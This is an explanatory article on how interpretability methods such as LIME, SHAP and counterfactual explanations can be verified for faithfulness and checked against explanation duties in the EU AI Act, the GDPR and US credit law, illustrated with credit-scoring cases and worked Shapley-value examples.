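# Verifying interpretability methods against safety standards and legal requirements

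## What it means to verify an interpretability method

An interpretability method is a procedure that produces an account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output, or of how the model computes. Both this account and any statement that a bank or hospital gives a person based on it are explanations. Researchers built such methods because many modern models, especially neural networks, consist of millions of numerical parameters that nobody can read as reasons. Lenders and regulators are also interested in these methods because some laws require reasons for decisions. In the United States, a creditor that refuses an applicant must state its principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) explains that companies have proposed using interpretability methods to write these notices. The European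 Union's AI Act contains a comparable duty for certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring. Somebody has to check any method that supplies such reasons.

Engineers verify things by checking them against written requirements, but interpretability is hard to check this way. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (Vonderhaar, Couder et al., 2026) calls it an "immeasurable requirement" because a customer can ask for it, but there is no agreed quantity to measure. Part of the difficulty is that researchers have commonly designed an algorithm first and shown its uses afterwards, as *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming et al., 2024) observes. The inventors of LIME, one of the best-known methods, never defined which features a correct explanation would pick out, so whatever LIME highlights counts as important by definition, and a tester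 has nothing to compare its output against.

### The main kinds of method

Feature attribution, the predominant approach, scores each input feature by its contribution to one output. LIME does this by fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case. SHAP, another widely used method, divides the output among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. In an example from LIME's inventors, repeated by Haufe and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME marks sneezing and headache as counting towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it, and a doctor can then judge whether to trust the prediction.

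A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives the standard example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have received it with an income of £45,000. The same refusal can have several true counterfactual explanations, since different changes might each have led to approval.

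Some designers say their models need no separate interpretability method because a person can follow the model itself. *Get Your Act Together* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) gives the example of a linear regression that predicts a country's future population from past figures. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) warns against accepting the label "inherently interpretable" without evidence. Researchers had applied the label to attention, the weights that determine how much a language model draws on each word of a text, but later work cast doubt on whether those weights reflect the model's reasoning.

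Mechanistic interpretability studies a network's internal components and what they compute. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish using the masculine "El doctor". An investigator finds a neuron whose activity determines that choice. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male", and the investigator cannot tell which from that data. If it represents "doctor", the model infers sex from profession, which may be an unwanted bias, whereas if it represents "male", the model merely expresses a sex already given in the sentence. The investigator needs sentences in which only one of the two properties is present. Lee and colleagues therefore ask that claims about components be falsifiable,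 reproducible and predictive.

### Verification, validation, proof and conformity

The terms specification, verification and validation are older than machine learning, and a household smoke alarm illustrates them simply. Suppose the maker requires the alarm to reach 85 decibels at three metres within thirty seconds of smoke reaching a stated density. This is a specification, a requirement precise enough for a test or proof to decide whether the alarm meets it. Verification is checking the alarm against the specification, which a laboratory can do by filling a chamber with smoke and measuring how quickly the alarm sounds and how loud it is. Validation is checking that the specification captures what households need. An alarm might pass every chamber test and still fail to wake someone sleeping behind a closed door. The maker would then have to change the specification, even though the alarm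 meets it.

Formal verification mathematically proves that a property holds for every case in a stated domain, rather than testing a sample of cases. An engineer could formally verify the short program on a smoke alarm's chip by proving that it switches the siren on for every sensor reading above the threshold, at every battery voltage in the permitted range. The proof would not cover a sensor clogged with dust, and nobody can write such a proof for how smoke drifts along a hallway.

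Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a product's maker or an outside body establishes that the product meets legal requirements. It draws on test reports and proofs to reach a legal result. With AI, unlike with smoke alarms, it can be unclear what counts as the product. Gyevnar and colleagues noted that the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act left unclear whether an assessor should examine an explanation tool separately or together with the model. They argued for assessing them together because the tool has to suit the particular model it explains.

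Verification can succeed against a specification that leaves out something important. Vonderhaar and colleagues break interpretability down into requirements that an engineer can check, such as that the development process shall save the training data, the preprocessing steps and the fitted function. This worked rather well for a simple linear regression, where they rebuilt the same line in a spreadsheet from the saved records. For a more complex model, one requirement is that the process save its counterfactual explanations, but a process that saved false ones would also meet it. The verification checks the record-keeping but doesn't test whether an explanation matches the model.

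Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing which reasons to list in a credit refusal notice. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in their scores among factors using a version of the Shapley value, and names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues describe a hypothetical applicant for whom a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points of risk (on a log-odds scale), but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The procedure assigns 2 of the 4 joint points to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Correcting the credit-use figure alone would remove all 4 points, but if that figure was wrong, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

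The software in this example has computed exactly what its designers specified. Whether "principal reason" should mean "largest allotted share" is a question of validation. The obvious alternative, ranking entries by the effect of correcting each one alone, has its own defect. If either of two bad entries is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one changes nothing, so this ranking would attribute the penalty to neither. A proof cannot settle which definition is right. Haufe and colleagues concede that nobody can readily validate a formalisation by formal means, and they recommend that specialists from several disciplines work towards agreement on it with the people who need the explanation.

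### Three claims about a refused loan

People may call an explanation good because it matches what the model computes (researchers call this faithfulness), because the person who receives it can understand and use it, or because it shows that the model meets a legal or safety requirement. An explanation of a refused loan, for example, can meet one of these standards and fail another.

In July 2015 the company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties who was trying to buy building materials online. He had no payment defaults, and the company did not look at his income. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the scoring system gave him points for his place of residence, sex, age and mother tongue, based on how common poor credit records were in each group. He would have qualified if he had been a woman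 or a Swedish speaker.

That last sentence is a counterfactual explanation. It is true of the scoring system and easy to understand. The man could not use it to obtain the loan, but it was strong evidence for a complaint against the model. Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited the practice in March 2018 and backed the ban with a conditional fine of €100,000. According to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the Finnish ombudsman considered this the first legal decision on discrimination in automated lending. A different authority ordered the lender to give him information on the logic of the automated decision, according to *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, a notice from the EDPB, the EU's data protection board. A lender could obey that order in full and still have an unlawful model. *Assessing Model-Agnostic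 XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) reflects this in its definitions, which count an explanation as faithful if it correctly shows a model's bias.

If the company had falsely told the man that his credit history was too short, he would have understood the explanation at once and could have acted on it. Shanklin and colleagues warn that a creditor could disclose an innocuous reason for a refusal that was really based on a protected characteristic. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation that convinces people "plausible" and distinguish this from faithfulness. They also show that an explanation can help people without being true. For example, a system could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would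 make better decisions, even though the highlights had no connection with how the model reached its answer. Better decisions by users are therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

An explanation can also be true but useless. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account, whom a bank advises to raise her balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34, assuming that being two years older will not matter and that a balance above $14,000 would be at least as good. Both assumptions can be wrong if the model is complicated. The bank's statement was correct for a 32-year-old with her income and a balance of exactly $14,000, but she will be 34 when she reapplies.

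An explanation can provide limited evidence of compliance even when the other two claims fail. Suppose a rule forbids a lender's model from receiving an applicant's mother tongue, and the lender gives an auditor a long table of the model's inputs and weights. The table correctly has no row for mother tongue, but a clerical error has swapped the weights of income and account balance. The table misstates how the model treats applicants, and few of them could understand it anyway. It still supports the lender's compliance with this rule, provided the auditor has independent grounds for trusting the list of inputs. An explanation used as evidence therefore needs to be faithful only in the part on which the requirement depends.

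Even complete faithfulness may not be enough. An example from Haufe and colleagues can be adapted to lending. Let Y be a person's true ability to repay, and let X₂ be a number that represents a protected attribute and is unrelated to Y. The applicant's file contains X₁ = Y − X₂, a record that the attribute distorts. The best model computes X₁ + X₂, which equals Y. An attribution that gives the protected attribute a weight of one is accurate, but the model's output is statistically independent of that attribute because the model uses it only to remove the distortion. The model therefore breaks a rule against using the attribute at all but satisfies a rule that scores must not vary with it.

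### A verified method and a verified explanation

Testing whether an interpretability method works in general is different from checking whether a particular use of it works, just as testing a type of smoke alarm in a laboratory is different from pressing the test button on the alarm in the hallway. Research papers often blur this distinction.

In most negative results, a researcher finds a case in which a method misdescribes the model and concludes that the method is unfaithful in general. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this test too easy to fail, since an explanation simplifies the model and is bound to deviate from it somewhere. They suggest asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks or regions of input. A method that is unfaithful in general might still explain one decision well enough for an assessor to trust the explanation.

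A high rating for a method does not guarantee that each explanation it produces is good. Even a program that never returns an invalid counterfactual could give the $14,000 advice. Sovrano and colleagues rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on several properties. On whether an explanation includes only features that influenced the output, they gave SHAP 5 and LIME 2. They add that the ratings are meaningful only relative to the methods in the set, and that the compliance scores they calculate from them do not prove compliance.

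Günther and colleagues attach guarantees to individual explanations instead. Their sample card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises an applicant to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. According to the card, the advice remains valid for any higher amount as long as the applicant opens no checking account. Housing and other credits make no difference, but a change in job or number of dependants might. The card's wording reflects a condition that can be proved or disproved: the model approves every applicant whose features lie between stated lower and upper limits around the suggested change. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) calls for checks on both the method and its results, with rigorous definitions and computation for the method and certification for the results.

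In a conformity assessment, an assessor who examines a system before it goes on sale cannot check explanations of future customers' cases. The assessor must either rely on evidence about the method in general or require a separate check of every explanation.

### The question in exact form

Write f for the model, x for one applicant's data, M for the method, and e for the explanation that M produces for x.

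Shanklin and colleagues argue that calling an explanation e faithful to a model f is incomplete until someone specifies what e asserts about f, which other inputs to compare with the input x, and how to combine those comparisons into one verdict. For language models, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers rely on indirect measures whose results vary between tasks and models.

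Usefulness depends on the reader, so a specification has to name the reader, the task and the expected improvement. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test that combines faithfulness and usefulness, in which an observer sees a model's answer, with and without its explanation, and predicts what the model will do on a related input. If the explanation improves the predictions, that counts in its favour. If it does not, the explanation may be false or the observer may have misread it, and an assessor could not tell which from the score alone.

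A statement e is evidence that f complies with a rule R only if R is exact and someone can supply an argument that, if e is true, f satisfies R.

Which of these claims can be stated as a specification? What test or proof could an assessor use to decide whether each one holds, both for a single explanation e and for every explanation M would produce over a stated range of x?

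## What the law asks to have explained

A legal duty to explain can serve as a specification only if it settles who must give the explanation and to whom, what it must contain, when it is due and what purpose it serves. Four of the duties in the table come from the EU's AI Act, which divides responsibility between the provider, who develops or markets an AI system, and the deployer, who uses it. The other two come from older laws, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the American rules on refusing credit.

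| Duty | Who explains to whom | Content | Timing | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider to authorities and outside assessors | General logic, design choices, test reports | Before sale, with later updates | Showing that the system complies |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to deployer | Instructions for use; output the deployer can interpret | With the system | Appropriate use |
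| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider to the deployer's human overseers | Capacities and limits; means of interpreting output | During use | Monitoring and overriding the system |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to affected person | Role of the system; main elements of the decision | On request, after the decision | Exercising one's rights |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Company controlling the data to the person concerned | Meaningful information about the logic involved | On request, normally within a month | Contesting the decision |
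| US Regulation B | Creditor to refused applicant | Specific principal reasons | With the refusal, or on request | Correcting errors, deterring discrimination |

The law is fairly exact about who must receive an explanation and when. It is much less exact about what the explanation must contain, and most of the disagreement among lawyers and researchers is about this.

### Documentation, instructions and human oversight

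Under Article 11, a provider must draw up technical documentation before putting a high-risk system on the market. Annex IV lists the contents, including the general logic of the system, what its designers chose to optimise, the relevance of the different parameters, and signed and dated test reports. The provider must also assess which technical measures deployers need to interpret the outputs. A table of weights would show an assessor the relevance of the parameters in a simple credit scorecard but not in a neural network, and Annex IV does not specify what to provide instead.

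In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. Article 11 still requires documentation that demonstrates compliance and gives authorities the information they need to assess it. Small companies, and now somewhat larger ones, may provide the Annex IV material on a simplified form, which outside assessors must accept. The Commission still has to design this form, which will partly determine how much a small lender must disclose about its interpretability method.

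The same regulation lets the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, order companies to give it access to certain AI systems and to explain them. This power mainly covers systems built on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, when the same company or group develops both. The Office may appoint independent experts to help, and a company that answers its request with incorrect or misleading information risks a fine. The Office has the legal power, and possibly the expertise, to check the explanations it receives.

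Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The Center for Data Innovation's *The EU Should Clarify the Distinction Between Explainability and Interpretability* (2022) objected that the proposed law did not define "interpret" or set out the technical measures a provider could use to demonstrate compliance. The adopted Act does not define "interpret" either.

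The choice of verb matters because interpreting an output is different from explaining it. Suppose a scoring system returns 0.07 for an applicant. A loan officer can interpret this number after learning that it means a 7% chance of default within a year and is less reliable for people with short credit histories. Explaining the number would mean saying why this applicant received 0.07 and not 0.03. A provider can check the interpretation against repayment records without using any interpretability method, but it can't check the explanation that way. Article 13 does mention explanation when it requires the instructions to cover, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

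Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, avoid relying on it too readily, interpret its output correctly and override it. Slides by CERRE (2023), a Brussels think tank, quote an earlier wording under which overseers had to "fully understand" the capacities and limitations. In the adopted text, they must "properly understand" the relevant ones. This is more realistic, since even the developers of a large neural network do not fully understand it, but an assessor must still decide how much understanding is proper for a given task.

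A test of Article 14 would have to involve people. An assessor could measure, for example, whether loan officers catch more of the system's mistakes when they have an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system with unfaithful highlights would probably do well on this test, but it would be harder to argue that its overseers interpret the output correctly.

### When the articles apply

Articles 11, 13 and 14 were due to apply to uses such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but the European Union has moved this date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The stated reason is that the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready.

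Systems first sold before December 2027 do not have to meet these articles until their design changes significantly. For example, the supplier of such a scoring model can keep selling copies of it, and lenders can keep using them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. It gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. The amending regulation postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date.

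However, the right covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and Article 6(2), which classifies those systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. A lender could argue that no listed system is high-risk until December 2027, so the right does not apply before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators would have included the right in the amendment if they had wanted to postpone it. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives December 2027 as the starting date for reporting serious incidents with the listed systems. Like Article 86, that duty is in Chapter IX and depends on the classification, so the same reasoning would delay the right.

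The rule on older systems also helps the lender. If a high-risk system was on the market before the new date, the whole Regulation, not just the postponed sections, applies to its operators only once its design changes significantly. The Act's definition of operators includes deployers. On this reading, a bank that uses an existing scoring model would owe nobody an explanation under Article 86 until such a change. This seems the stronger argument, although the amended text does not mention Article 86. An applicant whom a bank turns down today would do better to rely on the GDPR.

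### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, her credit score was good. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. An Austrian court held in a final decision that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had not given her this information or sufficient reasons for withholding it. The court responsible for enforcing that decision asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the company had to do. The Court of Justice answered on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, and its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the answer.

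Scholars had disputed for years whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. Gyevnar and colleagues recount that supporters derived the right from several articles read together, but the regulation explicitly mentioned an explanation only in a recital, part of the non-binding preamble. Critics called it the "illusion of a legal right" and feared that companies could keep making poor automated decisions as long as they gave some explanation, even a useless one. The Court settled whether the right existed by reasoning from the purpose of the information. Article 22(3) allows people to give their point of view and contest an automated decision. They can't do this effectively without an explanation, so Article 15(1)(h) must entitle them to one.

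The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. "Actually applied" in effect requires the explanation to be faithful, so neither an invented reason nor a plausible account of how credit scoring generally works would be enough. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, which is why the Court held that communicating an algorithm is not enough. A company that hands over its formula (f in the earlier notation) gives the most faithful explanation possible, but most customers could not work out from it what to contest. The same is true of a detailed description of every step in the calculation.

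The Court indicated that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Readers of the judgment disagree slightly about the force of this statement. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* presents the information as a required part of the explanation, whereas the law firm Arthur Cox (2025) advises companies that it may be sufficient in credit scoring. The press release does not fully support either reading, because "could be appropriate" means that providing the information is an option, not that it is enough.

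A single counterfactual would probably fall short in many cases. If the company told the customer that a higher income would have changed the result, she would learn that it used her income but not that it also used her address, and she might never discover that it had the wrong address. The phrase about variation also doesn't specify which variations the company must report, or whether it may change one item at a time. An assessor with access to the model could check any such statement by rerunning the model on the altered data, but it would be harder to judge whether the company had chosen a useful one.

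Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its logic was a trade secret. The Court answered that a company must give the supervisory authority or a court any information it considers secret, and that body then decides how much the customer may see. National law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. An authority that receives both the secret logic and the proposed explanation could compare them, which would help with verification, but the press release mentions no obligation to do so.

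The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. As Arthur Cox explains, the Court had already held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment that a credit agency's score counts as such a decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. If a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence, Article 15(1)(h) may not apply. Article 86 of the AI Act is meant to cover some of these cases.

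### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law requires a narrower explanation. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a creditor must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses credit, it must either state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she may request them. Saying only that she failed to reach the required score is not specific enough.

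The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the creditor "actually considered or scored", a phrase that resembles the European Court's. It adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The European customer, by contrast, is entitled to know how the company used her data.

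The commentary describes two acceptable ways to calculate which reasons to give. A creditor may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who just passed, or with the average for all applicants, and name the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose a scorecard gives an applicant 20 points for the length of her credit history and 15 for her use of existing credit. Applicants who just passed average 40 and 30, so her shortfalls are 20 and 15, and credit history comes first. All applicants average 42 and 45, so her shortfalls are 22 and 30, and credit use comes first. A creditor that gives only one reason would therefore give a different one under each method, and either notice would be lawful.

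An assessor who knows which method the creditor chose can verify either notice with simple arithmetic. This works because a scorecard awards points for each factor separately, unlike a neural network or any model in which two factors matter only in combination, as in the hypothetical applicant discussed by Shanklin and colleagues. The commentary also permits other methods whose results are "substantially similar", but gives no measure of similarity.

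The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, concluded in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that creditors using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons, and that a model's opacity does not excuse them from doing so. In a later circular, the CFPB (2023) concluded that a creditor may not tick a reason on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms if that reason does not accurately describe why it refused the applicant.

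The CFPB has withdrawn both circulars. Its list, *Withdrawn Guidance*, dates the withdrawal of the 2022 circular to 12 May 2025, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) includes the 2023 circular in the same withdrawal. The law firm Krieg DeVault summarises the agency's reasoning: no one should rely on guidance that went beyond the law, and the agency should reissue lawful guidance only if necessary to reduce the burden of compliance. The agency gave this reasoning for the whole batch, so it is not a finding that opaque models are exempt. The statute, the regulation and its commentary remain, and a lender that listed inaccurate reasons would still violate them. But lenders and assessors no longer have an explicit official statement that these requirements apply to machine learning.

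### Newer duties

*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* points to another European law relevant to lending, the EU's new consumer credit directive (Directive 2023/2225). When a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, Article 18 lets the consumer ask the creditor for a review and for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. Article 18 does not require the processing to be solely automated, so it should cover some decisions that the GDPR right does not. Member states must apply the directive from 20 November 2026, more than a year before the AI Act's postponed rules on credit scoring take effect.

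South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers "high-impact" AI, including systems for screening loans. Companies must have a plan for explaining a system's final results, the main criteria behind them and the data used to train it, as far as this is technically feasible. The duty therefore depends on the state of research. If no method can reliably identify the main criteria in a large neural network, the company may have to explain little about them. Under the CFPB's withdrawn circular, by contrast, a lender in the same position could not lawfully have used the model to refuse credit.

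### Does the AI Act require explainability techniques?

Lawyers and researchers disagree on whether a provider can comply with the AI Act without using interpretability methods. *The Role of Explainable AI in the Context of the AI Act*, which analysed the proposed law, argues that the Act does not require these methods or ban models that nobody can inspect. It notes that the methods are still being intensely researched and have technical limits.

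The wording of Articles 13 and 14 lends this view considerable support. No article names a technique. The most relevant passages are qualified by phrases such as "where applicable", and Article 14 mentions "interpretation tools and methods available" only as an example of what an overseer might consider. A provider could plausibly satisfy both articles with well-calibrated scores, a frank account of where the system performs badly, and clear instructions on when to override it. Gyevnar and colleagues similarly warn computer scientists against treating the Act's transparency requirements as engineering instructions. They think it is better to ask which design decisions help or hinder the kind of transparency the law is meant to achieve.

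The preamble is fairly weak evidence that the Act requires explainability. The Center for Data Innovation noticed that recital 38 of the proposal used the word "explainable" where Article 13 used "interpret", and it worried that the confusion might outlaw the most innovative systems. The adopted preamble still contains "explainable", but recitals can only guide a court's reading of an article. They can't create a duty that the article lacks. The references to interpretation tools in Article 14 and Annex IV are somewhat better evidence, since they suggest that the legislators expected providers to supply such tools at least sometimes. Sovrano and colleagues make this kind of argument when they read Articles 11, 13, 14 and 86 as requiring explanations "explicitly or implicitly".

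Article 86 is the best argument on this side, and the Commission's original proposal did not contain it. Article 86 requires the deployer, who makes the decision, to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) describes it more broadly, as a right to explanations of decisions made by high-risk AI systems. If a loan officer weighs a score together with an interview and a business plan, the bank might satisfy Article 86 by saying how much the score counted and what else the officer considered.

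The bank can't give this answer if it refuses everyone below a cut-off score. The score is then the whole decision, and the bank can hardly state the decision's main elements without knowing what produced the score. It must either use a model simple enough to read or have a method of explaining a complicated one. The Cutter Consortium's *Explain Yourself* observes that the duty falls on the deployer because only the deployer knows what part the system played in the decision, and that the deployer will need the vendor's help to understand the technology. The Act does not mandate any particular technique, but Article 86 can in practice make an explanation method necessary when an opaque model's output decides the case.

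Even on the narrower reading, a provider can bring an interpretability method into the conformity assessment by relying on it for compliance. If the provider writes in its Annex IV documentation that overseers will use SHAP values to interpret scores, its case for complying with Article 14 depends partly on the quality of those values. A provider that relies instead on calibration and instructions gives the assessor no interpretability method to verify.

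*From Regulation to Interaction* (Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci, 2025) reports interviews with eight experts about explainability under the Act. The experts thought explainability depends on context and audience, found the law's vagueness an obstacle, and favoured rules for particular domains. The American commentary on credit scorecards is one such rule. It can be exact because it applies to one type of decision and assumes one simple type of model.

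## Whether an explanation matches the model

European and American law both require faithful explanations of refused credit, so a lender that relies on an interpretability method needs a way to measure whether its explanations match its model. Most of the measures researchers have devised depend on whom the applicant is compared with, and neither body of law specifies who that should be.

### The parts of faithfulness

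Under the definition Sovrano and colleagues use, a faithful explanation includes only features that influenced the output, omits none of them, and covers the model's whole rationale. The first two conditions have rough equivalents in the American commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*. A creditor may name only factors that its system scored, and must include any that was a principal reason for the refusal. The legal version is easier to meet. In a model with a hundred inputs, nearly all may move the score slightly, so a notice with four reasons would omit something that influenced the output. A test for omissions therefore needs a threshold below which an influence does not count.

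Many researchers also expect explanations to be stable, meaning that a small change in the input should change the explanation only a little. In the earlier notation, for every record x′ within a small distance δ of x, the difference between e(x) and e(x′) should be at most L times the distance between x and x′, where the tester sets L. Sovrano and colleagues rightly treat stability as separate from faithfulness. If a model penalises applicants who have lived at their address for less than twelve months, then applicants with eleven and twelve months should receive different explanations, because the same explanation would be false for one of them. A fairer test compares only neighbouring records to which the model gives nearly the same output.

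Some instability comes from the method rather than the model. LIME fits its simple model to randomly altered copies of the applicant's record, so two runs on the same record can produce different reasons. Sovrano and colleagues rate LIME 1 out of 5 for stability and SHAP 4 out of 5. They had ChatGPT draft the ratings and then revised every one against the literature, so the ratings summarise published findings rather than new measurements. An assessor could measure this instability directly by running the method twenty times on the same applicant's record.

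### Deleting and keeping features

If researchers build a model by hand, they know which features it uses and can check an explanation against them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that this knowledge is typically unavailable for the complex models that people want explained. Researchers usually alter the input instead and see how much the output changes.

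Let S be the k features that an explanation ranks highest, and choose a reference record b, such as the average applicant. Write x[S→b] for the applicant's record with the features in S replaced by their values in b, and x[rest→b] for a record that keeps S and replaces everything else. The two main tests measure:

- Deletion: |f(x) − f(x[S→b])|
- Retention: |f(x) − f(x[rest→b])|

A faithful ranking should give a large number for deletion, because the features that mattered have been removed, and a small number for retention, because they are still there. Researchers often repeat both tests for several values of k and average the results over many cases.

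A lender might score applicants with the formula 3 × income + 2 × history, in arbitrary units. An applicant with income 1 and history 0 scores 3. The average applicant has income 2 and history 2. Replacing the applicant's history with the average raises her score by 4, to 7, while replacing her income instead raises it by 3, to 6. An explanation that ranks history first therefore does better on the deletion test than one that ranks income first.

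The altered records can make these tests unreliable. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) discusses three linked fields in a credit file: the limit on a revolving account, the balance, and utilisation, which is the balance divided by the limit. An applicant who owes £4,500 on a £5,000 limit has a utilisation of 90%. A tester who replaces only the utilisation with an average of 30% creates a record that no applicant could have. The model was not trained on such records, so its output depends on how it extrapolates, and a large change in the score might show only that the altered record is strange.

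Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this problem by replacing the three fields together. That works well when an equation links the fields, but many fields are related without an exact equation. For example, replacing the length of a 20-year-old's credit history with the average might give her an implausible fifteen years of borrowing.

Another remedy is to draw the replacement values from real applicants who share the features that the tester keeps. This makes the records realistic, but the explanation can then include features that the model never used. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which a version of SHAP that fills gaps this way gave large attributions to irrelevant features. For example, a model might use place of residence and ignore mother tongue. If Swedish speakers mostly live in certain towns, knowing an applicant's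 mother tongue helps predict their residence and therefore their score, so the method would credit mother tongue with an influence that it does not have in the model. A lender could face an accusation of discrimination because of how its explanation tool fills in missing values. The accusation might still deserve investigation, since residence could be a proxy for mother tongue.

A third approach, which Krishna and colleagues attribute to Hooker and colleagues, is to retrain the model without the top-ranked features and see how much accuracy it loses. The retrained model is never given impossible records, but it is not the model that refused the applicant. Suppose two fields record the same late payment and the original model uses only one of them. A retrained model can switch to the other field without losing accuracy, so the test would wrongly suggest the original field did not matter.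 Retraining also requires access that an outside assessor may lack.

### One applicant, two main reasons

The deletion test above pointed to history as the main reason for the low score, but that result depended on using the average applicant as the reference. A Shapley value also depends on the choice of reference. To calculate it, one starts from the reference record, switches the features one at a time to the applicant's values, and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders.

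The average applicant scores 10 points. Changing income from 2 to 1 subtracts 3 points and changing history from 2 to 0 subtracts 4, in either order, because the score adds the two features. These are the features' contributions, and history is the main reason. The average approved applicant has income 4 and history 2 and scores 16. From that starting point, changing income to 1 subtracts 9 points and changing history to 0 subtracts 4, so income is the main reason.

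| Reference | Its score | Income | History | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (2, 2) | 10 | −3 | −4 | History |
| Average approved applicant (4, 2) | 16 | −9 | −4 | Income |
| Average of those who just passed (2, 2.5) | 11 | −3 | −5 | History |

All three rows give exact Shapley values for the same applicant and the same model. The last row uses one of the comparison groups that the American commentary accepts. A few very rich borrowers can raise the average income of everyone approved without changing the average among those who barely passed, so even "compared with successful applicants" is too vague to determine the reason.

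The deletion test can catch a programming error, but it can't show that the lender chose the right reference, because each explanation passes when the tester uses the reference that produced it. If the tester uses the average approved applicant as the reference, replacing income changes the score by 9 and replacing history changes it by 4, so income now has the larger effect.

Sudjianto and Burakov found the same reversal in a simulation of credit bureau data. One applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of her revolving credit. When she was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, the delinquency contributed most to her lower score. When she was compared with passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more like hers, and who used 27% of their revolving credit on average, her credit use contributed most. The second comparison seems more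 helpful to an applicant who wants to know what sets her apart from those who passed. But it also makes the delinquency look less important, partly because the lender chose a comparison group with similar delinquencies.

Two Shapley calculations that use the same reference group can also differ if one averages log odds and the other averages probabilities. In an example from Sudjianto and Burakov, half of the group has log odds of default of 0 and the other half has log odds of 4. The average of the log odds is 2. If the lender averages the probabilities first and then converts the result to log odds, it gets 1.05.

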